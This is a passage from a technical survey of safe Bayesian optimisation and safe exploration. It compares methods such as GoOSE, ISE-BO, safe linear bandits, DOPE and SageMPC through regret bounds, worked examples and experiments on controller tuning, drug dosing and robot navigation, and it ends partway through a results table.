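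The bound also limits the cumulative regret, because the constraint tests add at most B·t to it, where B is again the largest difference in loss between two settings. After that, the optimiser performs as it would if given a suitable safe set from the start. If its average regret falls towards zero in ordinary optimisation, it does so here too.

### Does GoOSE save tests in practice?

Turchetta and colleagues combined GoOSE with GP-UCB and compared it with SafeOpt and StageOpt on functions drawn from a Gaussian process. They used 40 functions of one parameter, each with 200 possible settings, and 10 functions of two parameters on a 25 × 25 grid. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 1 for the functions, and β was 3. All three methods used the Gaussian process bounds instead of a Lipschitz constant, so the experiments did not use the exact version covered by the proof.

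GoOSE's average regret fell faster than the other two methods' in both cases. The difference was clearer with two parameters, where the boundary of the safe region contains more settings that are irrelevant to the optimum. In an illustration with one parameter, StageOpt kept testing near the safety limit even though the best setting was already certified.

The comparison favours GoOSE because a single function determined both loss and safety, so the safe settings closest to the safety limit also had the highest loss. Tests at the limit therefore added as much regret as a safe test can. An engineer who cares only about the final setting would see a smaller benefit from GoOSE. The experiments also did not include SAFE-UCB, so they don't show how much GoOSE gains over the plain greedy rule.

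Engineers have used GoOSE to tune motion controllers. In simulations in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (2021), GoOSE and a constrained optimiser without a safety guarantee both found the best controller, but only GoOSE avoided constraint violations throughout. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) compared GoOSE with a version of SafeOpt that needs no grid, on a motion stage making 10 mm steps. Both methods produced controllers that reached zero position error after about 120 milliseconds, compared with 160 for an automatic tuner. Directing the search at a target made little difference to the quality of the final controller in this experiment.

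### Measuring what a test would reveal

Bottero and colleagues drop both the target and the expanders. Their method, ISE-BO (Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration and Optimization), gives each certified setting two scores. One measures how much a test there should reveal about the safety of other settings, and the other measures how much it should reveal about the lowest achievable loss. The method tests the setting with the highest score of either kind.

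The safety score starts from p(z), the model's probability that setting z is unsafe. The entropy

H(z) = −p(z)·ln p(z) − (1 − p(z))·ln(1 − p(z))

measures how unsure the model is about this. It is largest at even odds, where it equals 0.69. If the best guess for q(z) is positive and twice as large as its uncertainty, the entropy is only 0.11. The safety score of x is

max over z of [H(z) now − expected H(z) after a test at x].

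Here x must be certified, but z can be any setting. The expected entropy has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy by a bell-shaped curve. If z is at even odds, a test at x then reduces its entropy by about

ln 2 · (1 − √((1 − r) / (1 − 0.08r))), with r = ρ²·s²(x) / (s²(x) + σ²),

where ρ is the correlation between q(x) and q(z) in the current model. With almost no noise, the reduction is 0.38 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.09 for a correlation of 0.5. After 100 noisy readings at x, r is at most about 0.01 and the score is below 0.004. The safety score therefore cannot keep the search at a well-measured setting while other certified settings are more informative.

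The other score is max-value entropy search, which can stall when used alone. Let f_min be a possible value of the lowest loss, drawn from the model, and let θ(x) = (μ_f(x) − f_min)/s_f(x). The score is

average over f_min of [θφ(θ) / (2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ)],

with φ and Φ the normal density and distribution function, as in expected improvement. It equals 0.69 when θ is 0, 0.32 when θ is 1 and 0.008 when θ is 3.

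A rule that uses only the loss score stops expanding the safe region when interior settings score higher than boundary ones. Suppose the best guess for the loss at a boundary setting exceeds f_min by three times its uncertainty. Its loss score is 0.008, so the rule would prefer an interior setting with a score of 0.32. But if the boundary setting has a correlation of 0.9 with an uncertified setting that has even odds of being safe, its safety score is 0.38, which is higher than 0.32, so ISE-BO tests it.

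The safety score has the opposite weakness, because on its own it keeps the search near the boundary until the safe region can expand no further. Even then, the search reduces the uncertainty at the boundary to a very low level before turning to the interior. It could therefore certify the best setting as safe long before learning its loss.

Bottero and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of settings and with a simplified loss score, ISE-BO eventually certifies the best reachable setting and learns its loss to any chosen accuracy. Their reachable set, which does not depend on L, contains the settings that every valid Gaussian process model would certify after learning q accurately enough in the safe region. But the limit on the number of tests is much weaker than SafeOpt's, because it grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. With β = 2 and a tolerance of 0.1, the exponential factor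 alone is about 10⁶⁴, so the proof does not guarantee that the method finishes within a useful time.

### The safety score matters most when loss and safety differ

Bottero and colleagues tested whether the safety score was necessary by running max-value entropy search without it, confined to the safe set. They compared this search with ISE-BO, which includes the score, and with SafeOpt in 50 runs of 100 tests each, on random functions of two parameters. When the same function determined loss and safety, all three methods performed about equally well. When the loss and the constraint were independent functions, ISE-BO and SafeOpt still did well, but the search without the safety score did very poorly.

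Their explanation is that when one function measures both loss and safety, the boundary often looks like a promising place for the optimum, so searching for low loss also expands the safe region. When the two functions are independent, there is usually no reason to expect low loss at the boundary. Sui and colleagues also used one function for both purposes when they compared SAFE-UCB with SafeOpt, so their results may understate how badly a greedy rule does when loss and safety are separate.

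ISE-BO matched SafeOpt in these experiments. The two also performed about equally when tuning two gains of a simulated rotary pendulum, where both converged faster than the search without the safety score. ISE-BO did better on two problems designed to show its advantages.

In one of these problems, the path to the best setting crossed a stretch where q was barely above the safety limit. SafeOpt took longer to cross it when its Lipschitz constant was too high or too low. The other problem had four or six parameters and two equally good regions, but readings on one side had ten times the noise variance. ISE-BO accounts for the noise at each setting, whereas SafeOpt-like methods used only the model's uncertainty and divided their tests about equally between the two sides. ISE-BO therefore certified settings far from the seed sooner.

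### Choosing between GoOSE and ISE-BO

Bottero and colleagues did not include GoOSE in their experiments, so the choice depends mainly on the problem and on what each method requires of the operator.

| | GoOSE | ISE-BO |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | Needed for the proof, but not used in the experiments | Not needed |
| Other choices | Tolerance ε and the priorities | Loss and constraint should have similar scales |
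| Computation | Both sets, the expanders and paths to the target | A joint search for x and z at each step |
| What guides expansion | The current target | Information about the safety of any setting |

Both methods also need a suitable kernel and β. A mistake in either can make a test unsafe, whereas a poor choice of priorities in GoOSE, or of scales in ISE-BO, only wastes tests.

Like SafeOpt, GoOSE has to search a grid for expanders, which becomes impractical with many parameters. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) presents a version of GoOSE that needs no grid and runs the optimisation in parallel for real-time use.

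ISE-BO works with continuous parameters from the start. With six parameters, it must search over 12 numbers at each step, six for x and six for z, and this search has many local optima. A solver that stops at one of them may choose a less informative test, but the test is still safe because x must be certified.

GoOSE has a clear advantage when the operator knows the loss. It expands only towards settings that would be an improvement, and it can stop as soon as the target is certified, because the gap between the two sets is then zero. ISE-BO's safety score doesn't depend on the loss, so it can favour a test that mainly reveals whether some useless setting is safe. ISE-BO is easier to set up when L is hard to estimate and the loss is unknown.

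### When the target is misleading

GoOSE can also waste many tests if its target is unreachable. Suppose the certified region is a square of 20 × 20 settings surrounded by unsafe ones, and the target lies outside it. To reject the target, GoOSE has to show that the region cannot be expanded from any of its 76 boundary settings, which could take up to 76 tests if readings are exact. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the operator averages the readings at each setting separately, then with β = 2 and ε = 0.2 each setting needs 100 readings, or 7,600 for the whole boundary. A Gaussian process would reduce this number by sharing information between neighbours, but the greedy rule would not have used any tests to pursue the target.

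The bound on safety tests covers all targets together, because GoOSE keeps all its readings when the target changes and doesn't repeat tests at settings where q is already known to within ε. In the worst case, a series of misleading targets makes GoOSE explore the whole reachable region, and the operator saves no tests compared with a full map.

Misleading targets are probably most common early in a search with an unknown loss. GP-UCB picks settings where the loss could plausibly be low, and far from the data almost any loss is plausible. Early targets may therefore be remote, and GoOSE's first tests may not differ much from SafeOpt's. GoOSE saves tests later, once the readings show which directions lead to a high loss.

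Even a reachable target may not be worth pursuing, because GoOSE doesn't account for how small the improvement would be. An operator who cares about cumulative regret can estimate the break-even point, as in the two-valley example, and pursue an uncertified target only if enough tests remain to reach that point.

### Aiming at all possible optima at once

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, replace the single target with a set of targets. It contains every setting in the optimistic set that meets SafeOpt's condition for a possible optimum, whether or not the setting is certified. Their method then chooses the certified setting whose test most reduces the uncertainty at all these targets together. One version, VTL, minimises the total variance. For a single Gaussian process, this means choosing the x with the largest value of

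sum over targets z of c(x, z)² / (s²(x) + σ²),

where c(x, z) is the model's current covariance between the values at x and z.

Suppose all variances are 1 and the noise is negligible. A test whose correlation is 0.9 with one target and zero with the others scores 0.81. A test whose correlation is 0.4 with each of ten targets scores 1.6, so VTL chooses it. This makes the search less dependent on any one target, although the set of targets is also large at first if the loss is unknown.

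The researchers compared their method with SafeOpt and with Bottero and colleagues' safety score used alone. Their method did as well as or better than both on one- and two-parameter problems and in tuning a quadcopter's controller. SafeOpt did worse on the one-parameter problem and the quadcopter, which they attribute to its undirected and more cautious expansion. The safety score alone did worse on the two-parameter problem because it does not balance expansion against the search for a good setting.

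Hübotter and colleagues also prove that their method comes within any chosen tolerance of the best reachable setting without a Lipschitz constant or a grid, though the theorem does not give an explicit number of tests. They split the uncertainty at an uncertified target into a part that tests in the certified region can remove and a part that would remain even if the function were known perfectly throughout that region. If only the second part is left, more tests in the region cannot settle whether the target is safe.

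Goal-directed exploration has not replaced SafeOpt's approach. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025) cites GoOSE as a response to the wasted tests in safe exploration, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses pessimistic and optimistic sets for goal-driven exploration when the results of an agent's actions are uncertain. But *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* still choose among possible optima and expanders. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) does too, but it certifies settings as safe using the Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose between tests.

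## Linear and monotone problems, where a greedy rule can be enough

SafeOpt, GoOSE and ISE-BO all run some tests to learn about the constraint rather than to find a low loss. The structure of some problems makes such tests unnecessary, because searching for good settings also enlarges the certified region. Researchers have proved this for problems where reward and risk are both linear, and where raising one variable increases both.

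### How the plain rule stalls in a linear problem

In a linear bandit, each setting x is a list of numbers, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·x, with unknown weights θ. In the safe version, a second weighted sum, a·x, also with unknown weights, must not exceed a known limit b. In the earlier notation, q(x) = b − a·x. The goal here is to maximise reward instead of minimising loss, which is the convention in work on linear bandits.

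The setting 0 has no cost, so it is a safe seed with a margin of b. The operator may also scale any setting down, as with the dose of a drug. Small tests are unusually informative because cost rises at the same rate at low and high doses.

Even so, SAFE-UCB, the greedy rule with an uncertainty bonus, can stall. In an invented example, the operator gives one of two drugs at a time, at any dose up to a full dose. The cost limit is 0.5, and testing one drug gives no information about the other.

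| Full dose | True reward | True cost | Uncertainty about each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.8 | 0.1 | Almost none |
| Drug B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the best guesses are correct. A full dose of B is then the best safe choice, but its cost could be as high as 1, so the search can certify only half a dose as safe. The highest plausible reward for half a dose is half of 1.5, or 0.75, which is less than the 0.8 from drug A. SAFE-UCB therefore keeps choosing A and never learns more about B.

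### A larger bonus removes the trap

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) solves this by enlarging the bonus for uncertainty about the reward while leaving the safety bounds unchanged. Its proof mixes the best choice with a known safe one. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar argument that scales the best setting down. The derivation here follows this second argument.

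Let θ̂ and â be the estimated weights. With high probability, the estimated reward and cost of every x are each wrong by at most β‖x‖. The length ‖x‖ is √(xᵀV⁻¹x), where V is λI plus the sum of xxᵀ over all tests so far, and λ is a small positive constant. This length is small in directions the search has tested often, and halving x halves it.

The rule tests the certified setting with the highest score θ̂·x + κβ‖x‖. When κ = 1, the rule is SAFE-UCB. Let x* be the best safe setting, w = β‖x*‖ its uncertainty, and r an upper bound on the reward of any safe setting.

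1. The search certifies x when â·x + β‖x‖ ≤ b. Since â·x is at most a·x + β‖x‖, every x with a·x + 2β‖x‖ ≤ b qualifies. The true cost of x* is at most b, so the shrunken optimum αx* qualifies when α = b/(b + 2w).
2. The score of αx* is at least α(θ·x* + (κ − 1)w).
3. This is at least θ·x* if b(κ − 1) ≥ 2θ·x*, which is certain when κ ≥ 1 + 2r/b.

The highest score in the pessimistic set is therefore never below the true reward of x*, even while x* is uncertified. The uncertainty w cancels in the last step, so a single value of κ works for the whole run. With r = 1 and b = 0.5, κ is 5. Half a dose of drug B then scores 0.5 × (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 1.75, which is above 0.8. The rule therefore selects B, and testing it narrows the bounds on its cost, which allows higher doses.

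SGP-UCB needs a varied seed and a phase of random tests, whereas this rule needs only one safe setting with a known margin.

### What the larger bonus costs

The setting x that the rule tests has a score of at least θ·x* and a true reward of at least θ̂·x − β‖x‖, so its regret is at most (κ + 1)β‖x‖. Without a safety constraint, κ = 1 is enough and the limit is 2β‖x‖. With a margin b of 0.5, κ is 5 and the limit is three times as high as without the constraint. If b were 0.1, κ would be 21 and the limit would be 11 times as high as without the constraint.

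Pacchiano and colleagues prove that total regret over T tests in d dimensions grows at most as d√T divided by the margin, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per test falls towards zero. But the rule can be slow to abandon a safe but inferior setting, because it stops testing one only when κ times the setting's uncertainty is smaller than the shortfall in reward. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of tests, κ = 5 can require about 25 times as many tests of that setting as κ = 1.

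Some of this regret is unavoidable. For K separate options, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than the larger of √(KT) and 1/margin². In their simulations with four options, regret rose as they lowered the cost limit towards the cost of the safe option.

The operator must also know the margin in order to set κ. If the safe option's cost is unknown, the method first tests that option repeatedly. With a margin of 0.5 and a planned run of 10,000 tests, its formulas give between about 590 and 2,360 preliminary tests.

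Their guarantee is also weaker than the one used so far, because it limits the expected cost of a randomised policy, not the cost of each option chosen. In their simulations, one option has a cost of 0.5 and the safe option has a cost of 0, so under a limit of 0.2 a policy could choose the first 40% of the time. That may be acceptable for an energy budget, but not when a single bad choice can crash a drone. The version that scales settings down keeps the average cost of every tested setting within the limit.

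### Random draws instead of a fixed bonus

Moradipari and colleagues apply the same idea to Thompson sampling. Before each test, their method draws random reward weights around the current estimate, then tests the certified setting that would be best if those weights were correct. The random draw sometimes makes uncertain settings look better than they are, so the method tests them.

The proof works only if the draws are spread widely enough to overcome the pessimistic safety bounds. The spread is therefore multiplied by 1 + 2LS/C, the same formula as for κ, where C is the cost limit and LS is an upper limit on the reward. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows as d^1.5·√T, the same order as for Thompson sampling without a safety constraint.

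In simulations of 10,000 tests in four dimensions, averaged over 30 random problems, the plain greedy rule had high regret and safe Thompson sampling did much better. The greedy rule with an enlarged bonus beat Thompson sampling on many problems, but on one chosen problem its regret did not level off, although the theory predicts that it should. The constants in the bound may be so large that 10,000 tests are too few to show the levelling off. Moradipari and colleagues also tried steadily reducing the extra spread to zero during the run. This lowered regret in their simulations, but they have no proof for it.

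Another difficulty is that finding the setting with the highest score exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) reduces the computation with a method called S-COLTS, which randomises the estimates of both the reward and the safety constraint. S-COLTS finds the best setting for the randomised problem, then scales it towards the known safe setting until it is certified safe.

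S-COLTS links its random changes to the reward and constraint weights. It adds a random vector to the reward weights and subtracts the same vector from the weights of every constraint, so a draw that makes a direction look more rewarding also makes it look safer. This gives the true optimum a constant chance of appearing both safe and better than it is. Existing proofs give regret bounds that grow exponentially with the number of constraints when the changes are independent, but only logarithmically when they are linked.

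| Method with no unsafe tests | Regret grows as | Main computation per test |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged bonus, exact | d√T | NP-hard |
| Enlarged bonus, approximate | d^1.5·√T | 2d problems with curved constraints |
| Safe Thompson sampling | d^1.5·√T | One problem with curved constraints |
| S-COLTS | d^1.5·√T | One problem with linear constraints |

All four bounds also increase as the safe setting's margin shrinks. For S-COLTS, the multiplier is 1 + Δ/Γ, where Δ is the reward lost by staying at the safe setting and Γ is its margin. If Δ is 1 and Γ is 0.5, the multiplier is 3.

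Gangrade and Saligrama also give two versions for operators who don't know a safe setting. Both allow violations, whose total size grows as d^1.5·√T, so they don't meet the requirement that every test be safe.

### From single tests to sequences of decisions

In constrained reinforcement learning, a test is a sequence of decisions. An agent moves through a series of states, choosing an action in each and incurring a loss and a safety cost. It doesn't know the losses or safety costs in advance, or how its actions change the state. The aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the lowest average loss among policies whose average total safety cost stays within a limit.

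Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, carry the enlarged bonus over to this problem. They assume a safe baseline policy with a known cost, and call each run of H steps an episode. Let m be the baseline's margin below the limit, e the uncertainty about the loss and safety cost of an action, and p the uncertainty about where the action leads. DOPE then plans with

- a safety cost of (estimate) + e + H·p, and
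- a loss of (estimate) − (3H/m)·e − (H²/m)·p.

The bonus on the loss is thus 3H/m times the safety penalty for e and H/m times the penalty for p. Each step has a loss of at most 1, so H is the largest possible loss in an episode, and H/m corresponds to r/b in the linear problem. DOPE adds a second kind of optimism by planning as if actions led to the most favourable states that the data allow. The penalty H·p is large enough to keep the resulting policy safe even if this assumption is wrong.

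At first, the penalties may be so large that no policy qualifies as safe. DOPE therefore follows the baseline for on the order of S²AH⁴/m² episodes, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With high probability, every policy it uses is safe, and its regret over K episodes is at most of order S·H³·√(AK)/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the margin m doubles this bound and makes the opening phase four times as long.

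One experiment simulated video streaming to a device whose buffer could hold 20 packets. The aim was to keep the buffer from running empty while using a fast connection for no more than half of the ten steps on average. The experiment compared DOPE with OptPessLP, an earlier method that has a reward bonus and a pessimistic constraint but no optimism about where actions lead. Neither broke the limit. DOPE's regret began to level off, but OptPessLP's was still rising steadily because the method kept returning to the baseline. A third method, without safe exploration, learnt fastest but repeatedly broke the limit.

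OptPessLP also has a proven regret bound, so an enlarged bonus can guarantee eventual success and still be too slow to use. In theory, DOPE's opening phase is also long, at roughly half a million episodes for the streaming problem, ignoring constants and logarithms. DOPE also keeps separate counts for every state and action, so it suits only small problems. Because the limit applies to the average cost, a single episode can exceed it.

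### When more of one variable brings both benefit and risk

Many systems have a variable that controls how cautious a test is, such as the dose of a drug or the speed of a robot. Losalka and Scarlett, in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, call this the safety variable s and use x for all the other inputs. A single function f(s, x) measures both benefit and risk. It never decreases as s rises, and the goal is to make it as high as possible without exceeding a limit h. The loss and the safety margin are both h − f(s, x), so the best safe settings lie at the limit.

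The example is a clinical trial of a drug whose effectiveness and toxicity both rise with the dose. The goal is to find the highest tolerable dose for each type of patient x. For each x, M-SafeUCB finds the highest dose at which the upper bound on f equals h. Among these doses on the edge of the certified region, it tests the one with the greatest uncertainty.

M-SafeUCB is close to SAFE-UCB. Every setting on the edge has a lowest plausible loss of zero, so SAFE-UCB would rank them all equally. M-SafeUCB uses uncertainty to break the tie, and it doesn't need to compute expanders.

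To see why the search doesn't stall, suppose the bounds at an edge setting extend w above and below the best guess. The upper bound is h, so the true value of f is at least h − 2w, and the loss is at most 2w. The setting is therefore close to the best possible when w is small, and when w is large, a test there is informative and usually moves the edge. In the two-valley example, however, even complete knowledge of setting 2 could leave the search far from the best setting.

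Here, improving performance leads the search towards the safety limit, whereas in the experiments of Sui and colleagues it led SAFE-UCB away from it.

Monotonicity also makes the whole safe region reachable. Losalka and Scarlett assume that s = 0 is safe for every x, so the search can start at s = 0 for any x instead of crossing a chain of neighbouring settings. The function may have any number of peaks and valleys in x. If f is not monotone, tests remain safe as long as the bounds hold and s = 0 is safe. But the final map could be wrong, because it marks every dose below a certified one as safe.

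### When only the risk is monotone

A drug's effectiveness may peak at a moderate dose while its toxicity keeps rising, especially when patients take several drugs together. In *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, Losalka and Scarlett (2024) therefore use separate functions for reward and risk and require only the risk to increase with s. The best dose may then lie inside the safe region, so moving to the edge can increase the loss without leading to a better dose.

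Their method, M-SafeOpt, explicitly checks whether the edge is worth testing. It needs two more numbers: the fastest rate at which the loss can fall and the slowest rate at which the risk can rise as s increases. Suppose the certified range for some x ends at a dose of s = 0.4, where the risk could be as low as 0.7 and the limit is 1. If the risk rises by at least 1 per unit of dose, no dose above 0.7 can be safe. If the lowest plausible loss at 0.4 is 5 and the loss can fall by at most 4 per unit, the loss at any higher safe dose is at least 5 − 4 × 0.3 = 3.8.

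M-SafeOpt includes this edge among its candidates for expansion if the best loss it can already guarantee is 4.5, but not if that loss is 3.5. It also drops any x that cannot contain the best setting, then tests the most uncertain remaining candidate. Its average regret per test falls towards zero, but it is no longer greedy, since it treats some settings as expanders. Losalka and Scarlett argue that bounds of this kind on the two rates are unavoidable in general.

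### Why several valleys defeat both arguments

The linear proof depends on the shrunken optimum keeping a fixed share of the optimum's reward. When the loss has several valleys, a setting partway to the best valley can be worse than the seed. In the two-valley example, the certified setting closest to the optimum at 8 is 3, where the loss is 1, compared with 0 at the seed. The loss is known, so the bonus is zero and multiplying it by κ has no effect.

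If the loss is unknown, a larger κ helps because it increases the bonus without widening the bounds on q. By the same rough calculation, κ = 5 extends the certified region to about 4.2, compared with 3.25 for SAFE-UCB. But the ridge peaks near 4.9, so the search still turns back. Crossing it would require a κ above about 8.3, the height of the ridge divided by the safety margin of 1. The operator doesn't know that height beforehand, and as κ grows, the rule ends up simply testing the most uncertain certified setting.

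The monotone argument fails for a similar reason when the loss has more than one local minimum along the safety variable. Suppose a drug works well at a low dose, badly at a moderate one and best at a high one. Because toxicity rises with the dose, we know that any dose below a safe one is safe too, but we can't infer that a higher dose is safe. A greedy search settles on the low dose because the doses it would have to test before reaching the high one have a higher loss.

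## Systems that must travel safely between tests

An operator tuning a drone's controller can try any certified pair of gains on the next flight. A rover that measures the ground under its wheels must drive to each place it tests and satisfy q(x) ≥ 0 throughout the journey, not only where it takes a reading. This leaves fewer possible tests, adds travel to each one, and creates new ways for a search to get stuck.

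### Getting there and back

For a robot, x is its whole state, which may include speed and heading as well as position. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If the certified ground ends 6 metres ahead, the car will overrun it, even though its current position is safe. At 5 metres per second it would need only 2.5 metres and could stop in time.

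Prajapat and colleagues therefore allow a test only if the robot has a safe way back. Their robot starts from a home set, a group of states where it can remain safely for as long as it likes and between which it can move safely. A state z qualifies for a test if some plan lasting at most T seconds

- starts in the home set,
- passes through z,
- ends in the home set, and
- keeps l(x) ≥ 0 at every state x along the way.

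These states form the pessimistic reach-and-return set. Replacing the last condition with u(x) ≥ ε gives the optimistic version.

The choice of home set affects how far ahead a car must plan. If the set contains only the starting point, every plan must leave time to drive all the way back. The car can instead treat any standstill on certified ground as home, provided it can drive safely between these places. Returning home may then require only braking, so the car can plan over a much shorter horizon.

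Turchetta and colleagues make the same two checks on a network of states with one-way links. They exclude a state, even one that satisfies the constraint, if no safe path leads to it or if its only exit leads to a state that may be unsafe.

### When no rule can explore

Safe exploration is impossible for some systems. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate only counter-clockwise, with an unsafe region somewhere ahead of it. To learn more about that region, the pendulum has to approach the edge of the arc certified as safe. It cannot turn back, and it can return to its starting point only through the uncertified rest of the circle. By the time it detects the obstacle, it cannot avoid a collision.

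No sampling rule can solve this, because the problem comes from how the pendulum moves. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such systems by requiring that the robot can visit the edge of the certified region and return. They make an exception only for places it could not visit and return from even without unknown hazards. Systems that can make small corrections in any direction around their path generally meet this condition, and their examples include cars, wheeled robots and drones.

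This problem looks the same as a stall in the logs described earlier. Before changing the sampling rule, the operator should check whether the robot has a safe plan for reaching the edge and returning. If it doesn't, the remedy may be a longer planning horizon, a larger home set or a different machine.

### How SageMPC gets round an obstacle

In an earlier example, a greedy robot stopped at a wall with a gap to one side. SageMPC, the algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, can find such a gap. It uses model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. It assumes that the robot knows the loss and its own dynamics, meaning how its controls change its state. It works as follows:

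1. Find the optimistic goal, which is the state with the lowest loss in the optimistic reach-and-return set, among states where the robot could stay still.
2. Find the pessimistic goal in the same way, using the pessimistic set.
3. If the pessimistic goal or the robot's current state has a loss no higher than the optimistic goal's, go there and stop. This is the gap test applied to a robot.
4. Otherwise, find the certified state closest to the optimistic goal where the uncertainty u(x) − l(x) is at least ε. The robot must be able to reach it from its current state and then return home safely.
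5. Go there, take a reading, update the bounds and return to step 1.

The robot must always have a safe way home. If step 4 finds no suitable state, the robot follows its last plan home and searches again from there, but Prajapat and colleagues found that this seldom happens. They also let the operator choose how to measure "closest", for instance by straight-line distance or travel time.

Step 4 gets the robot past a wall by requiring each test to be at an uncertain state. At first, the closest uncertain state is directly in front of the goal, which is also where a greedy robot would go. Once the robot knows q there to within ε, that state no longer counts as uncertain, so the robot runs its next test further along the wall. It continues along the wall until it finds a gap or shows that there is no safe way through.

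### Why the number of tests does not depend on the grid

Step 4 always yields a state while the optimistic goal is better than the pessimistic one. To see why, suppose that the uncertainty is below ε everywhere in the pessimistic reach-and-return set, but the optimistic goal lies outside it. The optimistic route to the goal starts at home, so it must cross the edge of the certified region, where l(x) = 0. Every state on that route has u(x) ≥ ε, so the uncertainty at the crossing is at least ε, which contradicts the assumption. The argument works only if the robot can visit the crossing point and return, which is why it fails for the pendulum.

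The limit on the number of tests follows from the total information available. The squared uncertainties at the tested states add up to at most Cβ_n²γ_n after n tests. Each test contributes at least ε², so

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ C / ε²,

with the same C as in SafeOpt's bound. SafeOpt's bound also contains the number of reachable settings, |R|, which increases as the operator refines the grid. This one has no such term, so with the values used earlier for SafeOpt it allows about 14,000 tests instead of 14 million.

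The bound holds for any rule that tests only where the uncertainty is at least ε. A robot can therefore test a nearby place that meets this threshold instead of always travelling to the most uncertain place, which could send it back and forth across the map. However, the bound limits the number of readings but not the distance travelled. Prajapat and colleagues bound the total time by n(T + T_c), where T_c is the longest time the robot needs to move between two states in the home set.

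### What the simulations compared

Prajapat and colleagues tested three versions of their method on a simulated wheeled robot. SageOC returns home after every reading, SageMPC replans from its current position, and a third version also uses the true Lipschitz constant to certify more ground as safe. The two tasks were mapping the whole safe area and reaching a goal. They ran each version 40 times per task, four times in each of ten random environments.

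All three versions, none of which is greedy, completed both tasks without entering an unsafe state. Replanning on the spot saved time in both tasks, and using the Lipschitz constant saved more. The constant helped less when the robot had a goal, because the robot was already taking most of its readings near the edge of the certified region.

Three demonstrations with a simulated car come closer to testing for stalling. In one, a large obstacle lay between the car and its goal, and the car had to explore almost the whole area before it found a way round. It took 146 readings, far fewer than the thousands the bound would typically allow. A greedy car would probably have stopped on the near side of the obstacle, but Prajapat and colleagues did not test one. In another demonstration, the goal itself was unsafe, and the car settled at the best reachable place without exploring everything.

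Planning was fast enough for slow driving. The longest calculation took 259 milliseconds, in the run with the large obstacle, where the growing number of readings slowed the Gaussian process.

### A planner that kept waiting

Optimism about the constraint is not enough to prevent a stall, as Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) found with their planner, SPO-LF, in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*. SPO-LF guides a robot that moves across a grid and incurs a loss at every step. The loss and the constraint are unknown, but sensors describe the squares within view, and the model predicts loss and safety from weighted sums of these sensor features. Safety can therefore change abruptly from one square to the next, as it does at the edge of a road, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

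At each step the planner finds the route through the optimistic set with the lowest plausible loss. The robot moves to the first square on that route if it is certified, and otherwise takes the best certified step. Wachi and colleagues observed that the best certified step was often to stay put, with the plan of entering the desired square on the next move. The square was still uncertified then, so the robot stayed put again.

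Suppose a planner minimises the number of steps to a goal, and the goal is the uncertified square next to the robot. Waiting once and then entering takes two steps. Visiting similar ground elsewhere, which could show that the square is safe, takes six steps including the return, so the planner waits. Another reading from the same square adds little information, so the comparison is the same at the next step and the planner waits again.

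This robot has the right target, unlike a greedy one, but it stalls because nothing makes it run the tests that would certify the target as safe. GoOSE and SageMPC avoid this by requiring each safety test to be at a state where q is still uncertain.

Wachi and colleagues added a rule they call event-triggered safe expansion. It applies when the step the robot would take without the safety constraint differs from the best certified step. The robot then ignores the loss and plans a path through certified squares that passes through as much uncertainty as possible. It follows this path until it reaches the most uncertain square, then returns to minimising the loss.

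In tests on a 25 × 25 grid, the robot could see the features of a 7 × 7 area in front of it. With the expansion rule, SPO-LF came close to the lowest achievable loss sooner than methods that first mapped the safe region. Without the rule, it often got stuck at a square with a higher loss, though the paper doesn't report how often. SPO-LF made no unsafe moves, compared with an average of 3.4 for a version that ignored safety and 49 for random movement.

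The expansion rule is less selective than those of GoOSE or SageMPC. It sends the robot to the most uncertain certified square, even if a reading there gives little information about the square the robot wanted to enter. This waste is limited because the same features predict loss and safety in this model, so a reading taken to learn about one usually helps predict the other.

Wachi and colleagues prove that if the robot's planning horizon is long enough, its policy is close to optimal on all but a limited number of steps. They do not prove that the robot finds the whole safe region, because it explores safety only when it needs to in order to reach a low loss.

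### Fewer readings or less driving

Turchetta and colleagues tested GoOSE on robots that had to find a safe path to a fixed goal, and compared it with two earlier methods. SMDP explores the whole safe region regardless of the goal. SEO plans for a low loss, here the distance to the goal, but is not designed to gather information about the constraint, so it is the closest of the three to a greedy rule. SEO is not guaranteed to find a path even if one exists.

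GoOSE prioritised each candidate state by combining the cost of reaching it through certified states with the cost of continuing from it to the goal through the optimistic set. It gave the second cost more weight, which made the search more likely to find a first path early.

The first experiment used 800 random grid worlds, 100 for each of eight sizes from 20 × 20 to 90 × 90. GoOSE needed about 40% as many readings as SMDP to find its first path. SEO travelled more efficiently than GoOSE but needed far more computation, because it solved two planning problems at every step.

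The second experiment used maps of 16 places on Mars, with four pairs of start and goal on each. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 to be cautious. Each map was a grid of 100 to 150 squares per side, with squares 10 metres wide. The researchers fitted the model to each site using 1,000 noisy measurements at random places, of the kind satellite images could supply.

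| Average result, with SMDP as 100% | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
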